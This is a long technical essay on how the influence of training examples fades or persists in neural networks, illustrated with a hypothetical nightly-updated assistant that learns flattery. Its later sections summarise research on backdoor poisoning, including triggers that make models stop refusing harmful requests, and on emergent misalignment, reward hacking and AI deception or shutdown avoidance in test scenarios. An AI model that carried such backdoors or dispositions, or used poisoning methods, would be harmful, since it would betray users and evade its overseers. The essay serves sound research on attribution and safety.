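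The effect was stronger in larger models and still appeared with 200 articles. It weakened when the text varied between rounds. With only one gradient step per article, it was slight and appeared only at a higher learning rate. A real weekly cycle would probably produce a weaker effect, because the conversations would be new each time. Yang and colleagues measured loss rather than influence, so their results don't show how much of the recovery depended on the first use of an article.

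Influence can return in the same way. Suppose the nightly assistant's warmth towards a user's own work is g × w, where g ranges from 0 to 1 according to how far the model treats a conversation as casual, and an old rating raised w by 0.5. If three months of office work set g to 0, the rating has no influence on any reply, and a perfect retraining test would give exactly zero. But the gradient of w is also zero, because the replies no longer depend on w, so the office data can't erase the rating's change to w. When casual conversations return and set g back to 1, the influence is 0.5 again, apart from weight decay. Over the 9,000 steps in those three months, weight decay would leave about 76% of it at typical pretraining settings and 99.9% at gentle fine-tuning settings.

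Lee and colleagues found that an example's influence can reverse even when the dataset is fixed. If the data can also return to an earlier state, an example's age is an even poorer guide to its influence. For example, a rating from last spring could matter more this spring than one from the winter in between.

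## Early examples that change later learning and later data

An early example can also affect the current model even when almost nothing of its own update remains in the parameters. Early data can change what the network is able to learn from later data, and can change the later data itself, because an assistant that replies differently receives different feedback.

Retraining without the example on the recorded later data captures the change in learning but misses the change in the data.

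### Early blur and lasting damage

In animals, a critical period is a stretch of early life in which a sensory problem can do permanent harm. A child who has a cataract for too long may never see well with that eye, even after surgery. Achille, Rovere and Soatto looked for a similar period in image classifiers in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017). They blurred the CIFAR-10 photographs during the first passes of training by shrinking them to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging them again, then trained the network for 160 more passes on sharp images. When the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error rate was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images. A 40-pass blur did the most damage if it began around pass 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and little or none if it began much later.

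Networks that started with upside-down images or shuffled labels soon recovered once the data were correct, with no lasting damage. Random noise in place of the images did some harm, but less than blur. Achille and colleagues explain that the network learns nothing about images from noise, but wrongly learns from blur that they contain no fine detail. Bad ratings are more like shuffled labels than blur, so this experiment gives little reason to expect permanent damage from an early run of them.

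*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found critical periods in much simpler networks, whose layers compute only weighted sums. Separate pathways in these networks, such as one for each eye, compete during learning, and early deficits do more harm in deeper networks.

A toy version shows how such an effect can last. Suppose each eye's signal passes through two layers, which both multiply it by u for the left eye and by v for the right. If both eyes see a signal of 1, the output is u² + v². Let the target be 1 and the error e = 1 − u² − v². A gradient step then multiplies both weights by the same factor:

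u ← u(1 + ηe)

v ← v(1 + ηe)

If both weights start at 0.1, each eye ends up contributing half of the output. But if a patch covers the right eye at first, the left eye's weight u grows to about 1 while the right eye's weight v stays at 0.1. Every training step after the patch is removed preserves this ten-to-one ratio, so the right eye contributes only 1% of the output however long training continues.

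Weight decay doesn't correct the imbalance either, since it shrinks both weights by the same factor. It does reduce the contribution of early updates to the weighted sum of all updates. But each new gradient is proportional to the weight it changes, so later training keeps rebuilding the old imbalance.

### How much a higher learning rate repairs

Some of the apparently permanent damage from blur comes from the learning-rate schedule. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell by 3% per pass. A network that saw blurred images for 140 passes therefore began training on sharp ones at a rate of about 0.0014. When Pawlak reset the rate to 0.1 at the switch, the gap almost closed. Resetting it to lower values closed less of the gap. Achille and colleagues had found a critical period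 at a constant learning rate, so a falling rate can't be the whole explanation. However, a constant rate can also be too low to undo early learning.

In other runs, Pawlak corrupted only the images of certain classes during the early passes. The finished networks often mistook images from other classes for members of the corrupted classes, even when overall accuracy stayed high. Raising the learning rate again helped less than it had after broader corruption. A developer who tracked only general performance could easily miss an early effect like this.

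### Harm from good data in the wrong order

Training on part of a dataset first can make a model less accurate on new examples, even when nothing is wrong with the early data. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained image classifiers on a random half of a dataset and then on all of it. These "warm-started" networks fitted the training images about as well as networks trained on the whole dataset from the beginning, but did worse on new images. With the Adam optimizer, an 18-layer network reached 74.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after a warm start and 78.0% without one. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the figures were 51.7% and 56.2%.

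A few passes on the first half of the data were enough to harm the model. When new images arrived a thousand at a time, the gap widened as they accumulated. Logistic regression, a simple model with a convex loss, lost less than one percentage point in every test. This fits the mathematical guarantees that later training can't enlarge an early difference when the loss is convex.

The first half of the data remained in use throughout, so by the end both kinds of network had trained on the same images, and the difference between them came from the order of training. An attribution method would find no harmful images, and removing any single image from the first stage would probably change very little.

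Higher learning rates could close the warm-start gap, but then training took about as long as starting again from random weights. The resulting weights had little correlation with those from the first stage, which suggests that the networks recovered by losing most of what they had learned there. Restarting the learning rate closed the gap completely in Pawlak's experiments, probably in a similar way.

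Ash and Adams found a faster remedy, which they call shrink and perturb. Before each new round of training, they multiply every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and add a little random noise. This closed the gap, and the networks still trained faster than new ones.

Shrinking the weights also weakens old updates directly. In the nightly assistant, multiplying every weight by 0.6 fades an old update as much as 170 nights of weight decay at typical pretraining settings, or about 140 years at gentle fine-tuning settings. An auditor estimating how much of an update remains therefore needs to know about any such resets.

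### Too much training on the first experience

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) reports an extreme case of early data preventing later learning. The researchers trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. Normally the agent makes one update for each step it takes in the simulation, using a store of past experience. In the altered run, it took 100 steps and then made 100,000 updates on the data from those steps alone before normal training resumed. After almost a million more steps, it still had not recovered.

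Both agents used their first 100 steps of experience, so the damage came from the number of updates rather than the content of those steps. That setup is unrealistic, but an agent with nine updates per step, a far milder setting, also performed badly. Nikishin and colleagues then gave that agent's stored experience to a new network with random weights, which learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected adequate data but could no longer learn from it.

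Their remedy is to reset the last few layers of the network at intervals, or the whole network if it is small, and keep the stored experience. On a set of robot-control tasks, this raised the average score over the middle half of runs from 501 to 656 for one algorithm and from 569 to 762 for another. Also deleting the stored experience at each reset was very harmful. Resetting layers while keeping the stored experience therefore removes early examples' old effects on those layers, but the same examples can influence them again when the network reuses them.

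### Long histories and loss of plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning new material without any unusual early stage. This is called loss of plasticity, and it is distinct from forgetting. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of small tasks in a row, each of which required telling two kinds of photograph apart. The tasks stayed equally difficult, but accuracy fell from up to 88% on the early ones to about that of a linear model, or worse, by the 2,000th.

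In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues added classes to a dataset five at a time and kept training the network on all the old ones. At first the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes, but by the time it had all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower. A network controlling a simulated ant did much worse. Its reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed every attempt to walk. Most of the network's units had stopped responding, even though the ant's environment had not changed.

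A penalty on large weights, similar to weight decay, prevented much of this damage, and so did shrink and perturb. Continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values, worked best. It eliminated the loss of plasticity in the experiment that kept adding classes.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) provide the best language-model evidence in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*. They trained models with 5 to 314 million non-embedding parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of new text each time, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly its loss fell.

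Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The two smallest got worse from the first cycle, while a model with 83 million parameters got worse only after the seventh. The largest improved by more than 1.5% before it got worse. The decline began later in larger models, but not in proportion to their size, so scale alone probably delays the problem without preventing it. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also saw plasticity loss when they mixed the languages throughout training, so it does not require sudden changes in the data.

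The experiments used a weight decay of 0.1 and learning rates of at least 0.001. At those settings, less than 0.1% of an update's weight remains after one cycle of about 76,000 steps. Each cycle presents the same languages in the same order, so a model after cycle 30 differs from one after cycle 20 mainly in the length of its earlier history. Because the updates from that history have almost disappeared from the weighted sum, the history must have affected the model through the later updates it shaped.

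Longer conventional pretraining can also make a model harder to fine-tune. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports this for several existing models of different sizes, and its theoretical analysis suggests that the problem is worst when the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks are poorly matched.

Ren and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why models lose their ability to learn. A language model's last matrix, the readout w, turns its internal state into a score for each token. During training, the error signal g from those scores passes back through the readout and reaches the earlier layers as wᵀg. If long training has changed w so that wᵀg is small for the error signals a new task produces, the earlier layers learn little from that task. They found that this transmission weakened as models lost their ability to learn. Restoring the readout recovered part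 of that ability, and it helped more when transmission had weakened more.

A rating given to the nightly assistant in month twenty-three might have less influence than the same rating had in month two, because 600 nights of training have together made the model less responsive.

### Later data that depend on the model

The plasticity experiments mostly fix the later data in advance, but a deployed assistant's replies affect what its users do next. A coding model that drifts towards asking clarifying questions, as Cursor's did, makes fewer edits, so it gets less feedback on them.

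Rege separates two ways to test what happens without an early example. In replay, the learner that never saw the example trains on the data that the original learner collected. In recollection, it chooses its own actions from that point on and trains on the data they produce. The results are theorems about small formal models with a fixed number of rounds, and include no measurements on deployed assistants.

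For a small change in an example's weight, the two kinds of influence are related by

recollection influence = expected replay influence + Σ q̇(c) F(c)

The sum runs over every possible sequence c of later data. F(c) is the final value of the behaviour if the learner trains on c, and q̇(c) is the rate at which the probability of c changes as the example gains weight. The expected replay influence averages over the sequences that could have followed in the real run, and the sum corrects for the shift in later data. The sum is zero if the learner does not affect its later data, or if every sequence leads to the same final value.

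### An early failure that leads to a better choice

The correction can be large enough to change whether an example is judged helpful or harmful. The simplest case is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose.

Suppose an assistant can review a poem with praise or advice and keeps a score for each style, starting at 0. Users always rate advice well and praise badly. Each good rating adds 1 to the score for advice. Each bad rating subtracts 1 from the score for praise and, because the two styles share parameters, 0.2 from the score for advice. Advice is the better style, so its final score should be as high as possible.

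In round one the assistant tries praise and gets a bad rating, so the scores become −1 for praise and −0.2 for advice. Suppose this difference gives it an 80% probability of choosing advice in round two, compared with 50% if the scores were equal.

| Second round | Chance in the real run | Final score for advice | Chance without the first rating | Final score without the first rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
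| Advice, rated well | 80% | 0.8 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Praise, rated badly | 20% | −0.4 | 50% | −0.2 |

Replay keeps the second round as it was. Without the early failure, the final score would have been 0.2 higher whichever reply the assistant gave, so the failure looks harmful under replay. With recollection, the expected final score is 0.56 with the failure and 0.40 without it, so the failure helped by 0.16. The failure made advice 30 percentage points more likely in round two, and choosing advice there raises the final score by 1.2. The correction is therefore 0.30 × 1.2 = 0.36, which outweighs the direct harm of 0.2.

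Rege proves that the same reversal can occur in a standard bandit algorithm. The paper's informal explanation also describes an early failure on the worse arm, but a reward of zero causes no update in this algorithm, so the proof uses an early success on the better arm. Each later success on an arm adds η/p to the log-odds of choosing it, where p is its current probability. An early success raises p, so the next success adds less. If p is one half and η is greater than 1, this reduction is larger than the initial gain, and the early success looks harmful in replay. Recollection also includes the effect of being more likely to choose the better arm again.

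The two opposite effects in the proof can differ greatly in size. If the learning rate η is 2 and the other arm succeeds almost as often, raising p by 0.01 lowers the expected final probability of the better arm by about 0.0007 in replay but raises it by about 0.009 with recollection. The theorem shows that such reversals exist but not how common they are, and a learning rate above 1 is very unlike language-model training.

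### What the records can reveal

Rege shows that an auditor cannot, in general, calculate the correction from replays. This is true even if the auditor knows the probability of every possible later sequence in the real run and the result of replaying the altered learner through each one.

The proof uses a learner with one parameter θ, which is 0 after the first round of the real run and ε if the first example gets extra weight ε. The next piece of data is 1 with probability

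1/(1 + e^(−γθ))

and 0 otherwise, and the final parameter is set equal to it. In the real run, the probability is one half for every value of γ. Replaying the altered learner through a recorded 1 always gives 1, and through a recorded 0 always gives 0. All the replay information is therefore the same for every γ, but the influence with recollection is γ/4. It equals 1 if γ is 4, and −1 if γ is −4. The number γ describes how the environment reacts to a change in the learner, which can't be inferred from records of the unchanged learner.

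The correction can be recovered if the learner affects later data only through its actions and the auditor knows the probability of each action, along with the rule for updating the learner. Then the auditor can reweight the recorded sequences. Each gets multiplied, round by round, by the altered learner's probability of the recorded action divided by the real learner's probability of it. In the poem example, the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for advice and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for praise. Applying them to the replayed scores gives

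0.8 × 0.625 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 2.5 × (−0.2) = 0.40

which is exactly the recollection result. The method requires that the real learner could have taken every action the altered one might take, because a sequence with no chance of being recorded can't be reweighted.

This case includes users reacting to the replies they receive. If the logs contain every reply, a different reply is a different action. The condition fails if the model affects later data by a route outside the logs. For example, some users might leave after poor replies that the company never recorded, or engineers might test the new version privately and change the training data in response.

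Long histories can make the estimate imprecise even when the condition holds. Suppose the real assistant chose between two replies with equal probability, while the altered one would have chosen them with probabilities of 55% and 45%. After a thousand such choices, the weights would vary so much that, by a common rule of thumb, the estimate would need about 21,000 times as many histories as one made from the altered assistant's own histories to be equally precise. Removing a single rating would usually change the probabilities much less, but the company has only one history of its assistant.

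### Why small learning rates bring the two tests together

With a small enough learning rate, replay can be a good substitute for recollection. Rege proves this for the two-armed bandit if each arm's probability always stays between some constant c and 1 − c and no learning rate exceeds c/(1 − c). For a constant learning rate η and n further rounds, the difference between recollection and expected replay influence is at most

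L n² η² / (16c³)

where L limits how quickly the measured behaviour can change with the learner's probabilities. One factor of η appears because the example moves the learner, and therefore its later choices, only slightly. The other appears because those choices then have only a small effect on the final model. Halving the learning rate thus cuts the bound to a quarter, while replay influence itself shrinks roughly in proportion to η. (Rege also bounds the error from letting the later data react for only a limited number of rounds.)

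The bound also grows with the square of the number of rounds, so halving the learning rate and training for twice as many rounds leaves it unchanged. With c = 0.25 and η = 0.001, the bound exceeds the largest possible replay influence from the 16th round onwards. The true difference may still be small after that, but the theorem no longer rules out a reversed sign.

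## Learned dispositions that outlast the data that taught them

Rege's results concern what happens when training leaves out a single example. The nightly assistant's flattery is a disposition, a tendency that shows in replies to all kinds of prompts, and the assistant may have learned it from hundreds of ratings. Such a disposition can stay at full strength even when leaving out any one of those ratings would have no measurable effect.

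### A thousand ratings for a habit that needs two hundred

Suppose that on its first night the assistant trains on 1,000 ratings that reward flattery. Each rating adds one unit to some internal quantity, and the habit of flattering grows in proportion to that quantity until it reaches full strength at 200 units. The assistant would flatter just as much if training had skipped one rating, or even 800 of them, but it would not have the habit if training had skipped all 1,000.

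Each rating therefore has zero influence on its own, although the group accounts for the whole habit. Many attribution methods estimate a group's influence by adding its members' scores, which here would total zero even if every score were accurate. The sum can also be far too high. If a habit appeared only when 200 ratings were all present, removing any one would eliminate it, and the scores would add up to 200 times the real effect.

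The next case assumes that the units fade through weight decay, which halves an update every 231 nights at typical pretraining settings, and that nothing else affects the habit.

| Nights since the ratings | Left of each rating | Units left | Strength of the habit | Loss of strength if training had skipped one rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,000 | 100% | none |
| 300 | 41% | 407 | 100% | none |
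| 600 | 17% | 165 | 83% | 0.08 points |
| 730 | 11% | 112 | 56% | 0.06 points |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 25% | 0.02 points |

The habit stays complete for 536 nights, more than twice the half-life of the ratings behind it. A single rating has no influence until the surplus is gone, when its influence rises to 0.1 percentage points and the habit starts to weaken. Someone who tracked individual ratings would see no influence in the first year and a little in the second, and might conclude that ratings become more important with age.

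Real behaviours level off in much the same way. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when its prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. In one set of experiments they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, on harmless data plus a varying number of examples that taught it to stop refusing harmful requests after the trigger. They fitted a curve to the results:

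success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the whole dataset and β is the number of planted examples. For a dataset of 10,000, the curve gives these values:

| Planted examples | Success rate | Drop from removing one | Drop from removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 3.2 points | 11 points |
| 20 | 55% | 3.9 points | 55 points |
| 50 | 86% | 0.07 points | 86 points |
| 100 | 86% | 0.00004 points | 86 points |

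The formula's average error is 0.7 percentage points, so no experiment could confirm the smallest entries. But each data point behind the curve came from a separate training run, so the curve describes what happens when a group of examples is really missing.

Souly and colleagues also planted documents in pretraining data and found that 250 were enough to teach a backdoor to every model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor failed with 100 documents, so leaving out 150 of the 250 would have prevented it, though leaving out one would probably have changed little.

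### Why a habit might last

A habit may last because later data never exercise it, just as training on published poems left the two-parameter model's warmth towards business plans unchanged. If this is why a habit lasts, a few examples that do exercise it should remove it quickly, while much larger amounts of unrelated data should barely affect it.

Two experiments by Souly and colleagues come close to this test. They taught Pythia-6.9B to switch from English to German after a trigger. Training on at least 1,700 further batches of ordinary text, or about 1.7 million sequences, weakened the behaviour only slowly, but training on 2,000 pairs of German questions and English answers almost eliminated it. The two kinds of training also differed in batch size and other settings, so the contrast is only suggestive.

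Another possible explanation is the surplus shown in the first table. A habit taught by many examples can lose most of its support before the model's behavior visibly changes. To test this, researchers could train one model on 200 ratings that favor flattery and another on 1,000, check that the two flatter equally, and then give both the same later data. In the toy calculation, two years of weight decay would leave the first model with 11% of its habit and the second with 56%.

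A habit may also depend on features, or patterns of internal activity, that the model uses for other purposes. Flattery might share many features with ordinary politeness, for example, and ratings that reward politeness would then sustain flattery even if no later rating concerned a flattering reply. Some evidence of shared features comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes earlier work in which models fine-tuned on different narrow tasks converged on a similar internal direction for general misbehaviour. That work argued that this broad solution is more stable than a narrow one and matters more to how the model handles pretraining text.

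This evidence concerns what the disposition consists of and doesn't show how long it lasts. To show that, researchers would need to demonstrate that the disposition survives when later data still involve the shared feature and fades when they no longer do.

Raising the weight decay during later training could help to show whether a habit persists because it shares features with other behavior or because later examples leave it alone. A habit left alone should fade sooner under the higher decay, since no gradient restores it. A habit that depends on regularly used features should survive, because training keeps restoring them, as it would the features behind the assistant's English. These causes can also combine, and an assistant that flatters may attract feedback that keeps it flattering.

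### Planted behaviours after safety training

Researchers usually study persistence by planting an unusual behaviour, so they know what to look for. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to show two kinds of backdoor, and both survived standard safety training. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted most in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on written examples of good replies, was the most effective remedy and worked best on smaller models.

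Hubinger and colleagues added the behaviours in a separate stage after pretraining, using a large amount of dedicated data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether behaviours would last as well when taught by a much smaller share of the training data, scattered through pretraining. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which taught one of four behaviours. The models then went through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies.

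Three of the four behaviours left a measurable effect. After a trigger, some models wrote gibberish in up to 100% of their replies, and others repeated their prompts, including text meant to stay private. The third behaviour was a preference or belief, such as recommending one make of printer over another or believing that California is larger than Texas. It needed no trigger and appeared on questions kept out of the training data, so it is the closest of the four to a habit like flattery. The gibberish still appeared when the planted text made up only 0.001% of the data, about a million tokens.

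Complying with harmful requests after a trigger was the behaviour that didn't measurably last. Safety training contains many examples of how to answer harmful requests and presumably very few about printers, so this result fits the idea that habits last when later data don't cover them. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that their models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour properly, since the trigger often made them produce broken text.

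Most of the behaviours have no numerical measure from before the later training, because the tests require a model that can hold a conversation. The results show that something remained, but not how much had faded.

Shortly before the end of pretraining, Souly and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B five batches of examples that taught it to switch to German after a trigger phrase. They then trained it on clean text for the remaining steps, about a thousand. The trigger's success rate fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, much as Chang and colleagues found for invented facts. At first the model also sometimes switched to German after phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Training on clean text soon stopped this, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly.

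In three other runs, the researchers varied how densely they packed the planted examples. All three models learned the behaviour almost perfectly but then lost it at different rates. One model lost it faster than another at first but retained more of it after 3,000 steps. The strength of a behaviour when training stops reinforcing it is evidently a poor predictor of how well it will last.

Some of their evidence counts against the surplus explanation. When they planted examples at the start of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fine-tuning and followed them with 100,000 clean ones, the success rate dropped to nearly zero no matter how many planted examples the model had seen. More planted examples may still have delayed the drop.

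In one comparison using shorter fine-tuning runs, 20 planted examples worked if they came before the harmless data but failed if they came after it. The harmless training apparently made the model harder to teach but did not fully remove what it had already learned. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, and examples planted at the start were mostly ineffective in their other comparisons.

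### Tendencies that come from pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied how a model predicts an AI system will behave when that system could gain from deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. This is much more like a character trait than a backdoor, which ties an odd behaviour to an odd phrase. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one model they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face such situations and act well.

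Each model then chose between two possible actions in thousands of short scenarios. Before any further training, the model without the extra documents chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model with them chose it 9% of the time. Both models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, with two passes over 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of replies. After this training, when the prompt also asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model without the extra documents chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the model with them chose it 9% of the time.

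This comparison is close to ground truth for the influence of a group of documents, because the two models differ in whether pretraining included the documents and share the same later training. The group's influence was 36 percentage points before the later training and 25 points after it, although the second test used a different prompt. Each condition had only one training run, and adding the documents also changed the order of the other data. Still, a 25-point gap seems too large to have been caused by the change in order.

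The later safety data mostly concerned misuse by people, such as requests for dangerous information, and Tice and colleagues point out that this didn't match the risks in their scenarios. The disposition they had taught may therefore have lasted partly because later training rarely exercised it. Tice and colleagues also report that the disposition survived further training on harmless material.

The opposite disposition did not last. Documents about AI systems behaving badly raised the rate of bad choices from 45% to 51%, but had no effect on a second set of scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents. After the same later training, the model trained on these documents chose the bad action less often than the model without extra documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that practice with bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for safety training to target. If so,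 the documents' influence reversed during later training, and someone who tested the model only before that stage would have expected the wrong effect.

Their timing experiments produced a large-scale version of the thousand ratings. One model was trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of the good documents, spread throughout training. Another was trained on only 500 million tokens of them, in a short extra stage at the end. After identical later training, the first model made bad choices 13.2% of the time and the second 15.2%, so the additional 5 billion tokens seem to have made a difference of about two percentage points. This doesn't mean the early documents had faded, because a small late group may have been enough by itself, which would have made the early documents redundant even if they had kept all their effect.

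In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a more general reason why pretraining might prevail over later stages, which is that it uses much more data. They treat a language model as a compressed form of all its training data, and derive that when new data disturb the model, its fit to each older dataset changes roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, with larger datasets as stiffer springs that stretch less. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as safety training, a small disturbance would damage the model's fit to the safety data about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

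The derivation treats the model as if it compressed all the datasets together, so it doesn't account for the order of training or the age of an example. This omission is odd in a theory about what later training undoes.

In their experiments, they trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B first on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one kind, either positive film reviews or safe conversations, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The effect of the first stage fell quickly and then levelled off. Among three Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the early fall was steeper in the larger models. It was also steeper in versions of TinyLlama trained on more text, over a range of 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

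Models with more positive examples started higher but ended lower. If surplus examples protected a habit, those models should have ended higher. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains this as a stronger pull back towards the stable pretrained state, because deeper training moves the model further from it. However, the second set of examples directly opposed the first, so some of the fall must be ordinary learning. A better test would use neutral later data, to show whether the model drifts back without training that opposes the habit.

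In another test, Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning. They trained later copies on the replies of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the replies of later ones. The loss was lower for later copies trained on earlier replies in all 27 comparisons, though the difference ranged from 0.0002 to about 0.1. Loss also depends on how predictable the replies are, so a lower loss need not mean that the model returns more readily to its earlier state.

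Volume can't be the whole explanation. The documents Tice and colleagues added late in pretraining made up about 0.1% of the model's pretraining text, yet their effect survived billions of tokens of later training.

### Misbehaviour that a little benign training removes

Emergent misalignment is a broad disposition that forms quickly and can also disappear quickly. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to ordinary questions. They then fine-tuned it on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Its behavior improved as the number of conversations increased, and after 10,000 it gave almost no bad answers to the eight standard test questions.

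A little of the effect remained when the prompt looked like the original training data. When the researchers asked the model to fill its answer into a Python code template, it gave bad answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without the template. An unmodified model gave none. The 0.41% represents only about ten bad answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), and most were to two of the questions. The insecure examples as a group therefore still had some influence, but benign training had removed nearly all of it.

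Benign data worked much less well when the researchers mixed them with the insecure code instead of adding them afterwards. With a mixture of 80% benign conversations and 20% insecure code, GPT-4o behaved well on ordinary prompts but gave bad answers 22.3% of the time with the code template, and GPT-4.1 gave them 31.2% of the time. In a mixture, the model sees insecure examples until the last step, so they can keep renewing the bad behaviour in coding contexts while the conversations correct it elsewhere. Once the insecure examples stop, even conversations unrelated to code seem to weaken the bad behaviour in coding contexts. The amounts of data differed between the two experiments, so the order of the data may not explain the whole gap.

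More examples do not always strengthen a disposition. In the mixtures, bad answers with the template became more common overall as the share of insecure code grew, but on some questions they peaked at an intermediate share and then declined. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares to check this, and the difference between peak and trough was larger than the variation between runs. Removing only some of the harmful examples could therefore make the model's answers to some questions worse.

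MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had found a similar split in 2025, in misalignment that a model learns from reward hacking, which means earning high scores without doing the task as intended. Dubiński and colleagues report that this misalignment still appeared in some contexts after further training on human feedback. A month of blunt feedback on poems might end the nightly assistant's flattery about poems but not about business plans, even if it learned both from the same early ratings.

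Other results also suggest that reversal can take very little data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites two papers from the same year that found several ways to realign a model quickly. Souly and colleagues needed only about 100 corrective examples to cut the success rate of a language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, though not to zero. Zheng and colleagues restored a model's safety score with just ten refusals.

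Some of this speed may be an illusion. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, mostly because of the length of the responses in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, this rapid effect disappeared, and they could misalign and realign the same model repeatedly. Neither state was permanent, which is still evidence against a lasting disposition, but the number of corrective examples means little if the examples also differ in style.

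Emergent misalignment is also less common than the early results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It tended to appear late in fine-tuning, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, and stopping early often avoided it. A set of examples large enough to teach the task can therefore be too small to cause the misalignment, and examples from the end of the run may have a decisive influence on the model's wider behaviour while barely affecting how well it does the task.

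The measurements are also uncertain, especially when the remaining effect is small. Most of these studies use another language model to judge whether an answer is misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge or threshold is used to score the same answers. The usual rate also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. A remainder of 0.41% is meaningful only when compared with the result for a control model that the same judge scored in the same way.

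### From one later stage to two years of updates

Most of these experiments train in a strong disposition and follow it through one or two later stages. In the study by Tice and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning used about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of what pretraining had used. The Pythia model that learned from five batches to switch languages was then trained for about a thousand steps on clean data, which the nightly assistant would take in ten nights. Even the runs of 3,000 steps equal only a month of the assistant's updates, and its full history has 73,000 steps.

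The planted behaviours were strong, so the results are harder to apply to milder ones. A model that obeys its trigger almost every time may keep doing so even after the underlying disposition has weakened somewhat. A slight tendency to flatter probably has no such margin, so any weakening would show at once and each training example would change the behaviour more. The experiments could therefore overstate how long a mild habit would last on its own.

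But a deployed assistant rarely has a long period without reinforcement in which to lose a habit. In the toy calculation, 200 units lose about 0.6 units a night to weight decay, so three new flattering ratings every five nights would keep the habit at full strength indefinitely. If these ratings arrived from the start, the habit would still be at full strength after two years, and it would be at 89% even if the assistant had never seen the thousand first-night ratings that taught it.

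## When checking only recent examples is justified

Suppose the nightly assistant's company keeps ninety days of conversations and checkpoints. An auditor who retrained from those checkpoints could find the new ratings that sustain the assistant's flattery, but not the first-night ratings that began it. The auditor might defend checking only recent examples on two grounds, which are easy to confuse. One is that examples older than ninety days have little total influence on the behaviour. The other is that an attribution method that is accurate for recent examples is also accurate for old ones.

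Neither claim implies the other. TracIn, a widely used method from 2020, compares an example's gradient with the gradient of the tested behaviour at the step where training used the example, and doesn't reduce the score as training continues. If influence fades quickly, TracIn could be accurate for last night's ratings and still give a high score to a rating from two years ago. Exact retraining is accurate for examples of any age, but old examples may still matter, as one user's poem did in the two-parameter model.

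### How much influence a window omits

Suppose a model has trained for a million steps, with one example per step, and an auditor checks only a window of the last 100,000 examples. Each example has an influence of 1 when new, and how much remains depends only on its age. The omitted share is the total influence of examples older than the window, divided by the total influence of all examples. Both totals use absolute values, because otherwise two older ratings that raise and lower flattery by the same amount would cancel, and the auditor would seem to have missed nothing.

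| Influence left at age a | Total older than 100,000 steps | Total for the whole history | Omitted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life of 10,000 steps: 2^(−a/10,000) | 14,427 × 2^(−10) ≈ 14.1 | 10,000/ln 2 ≈ 14,427 | 0.1% |
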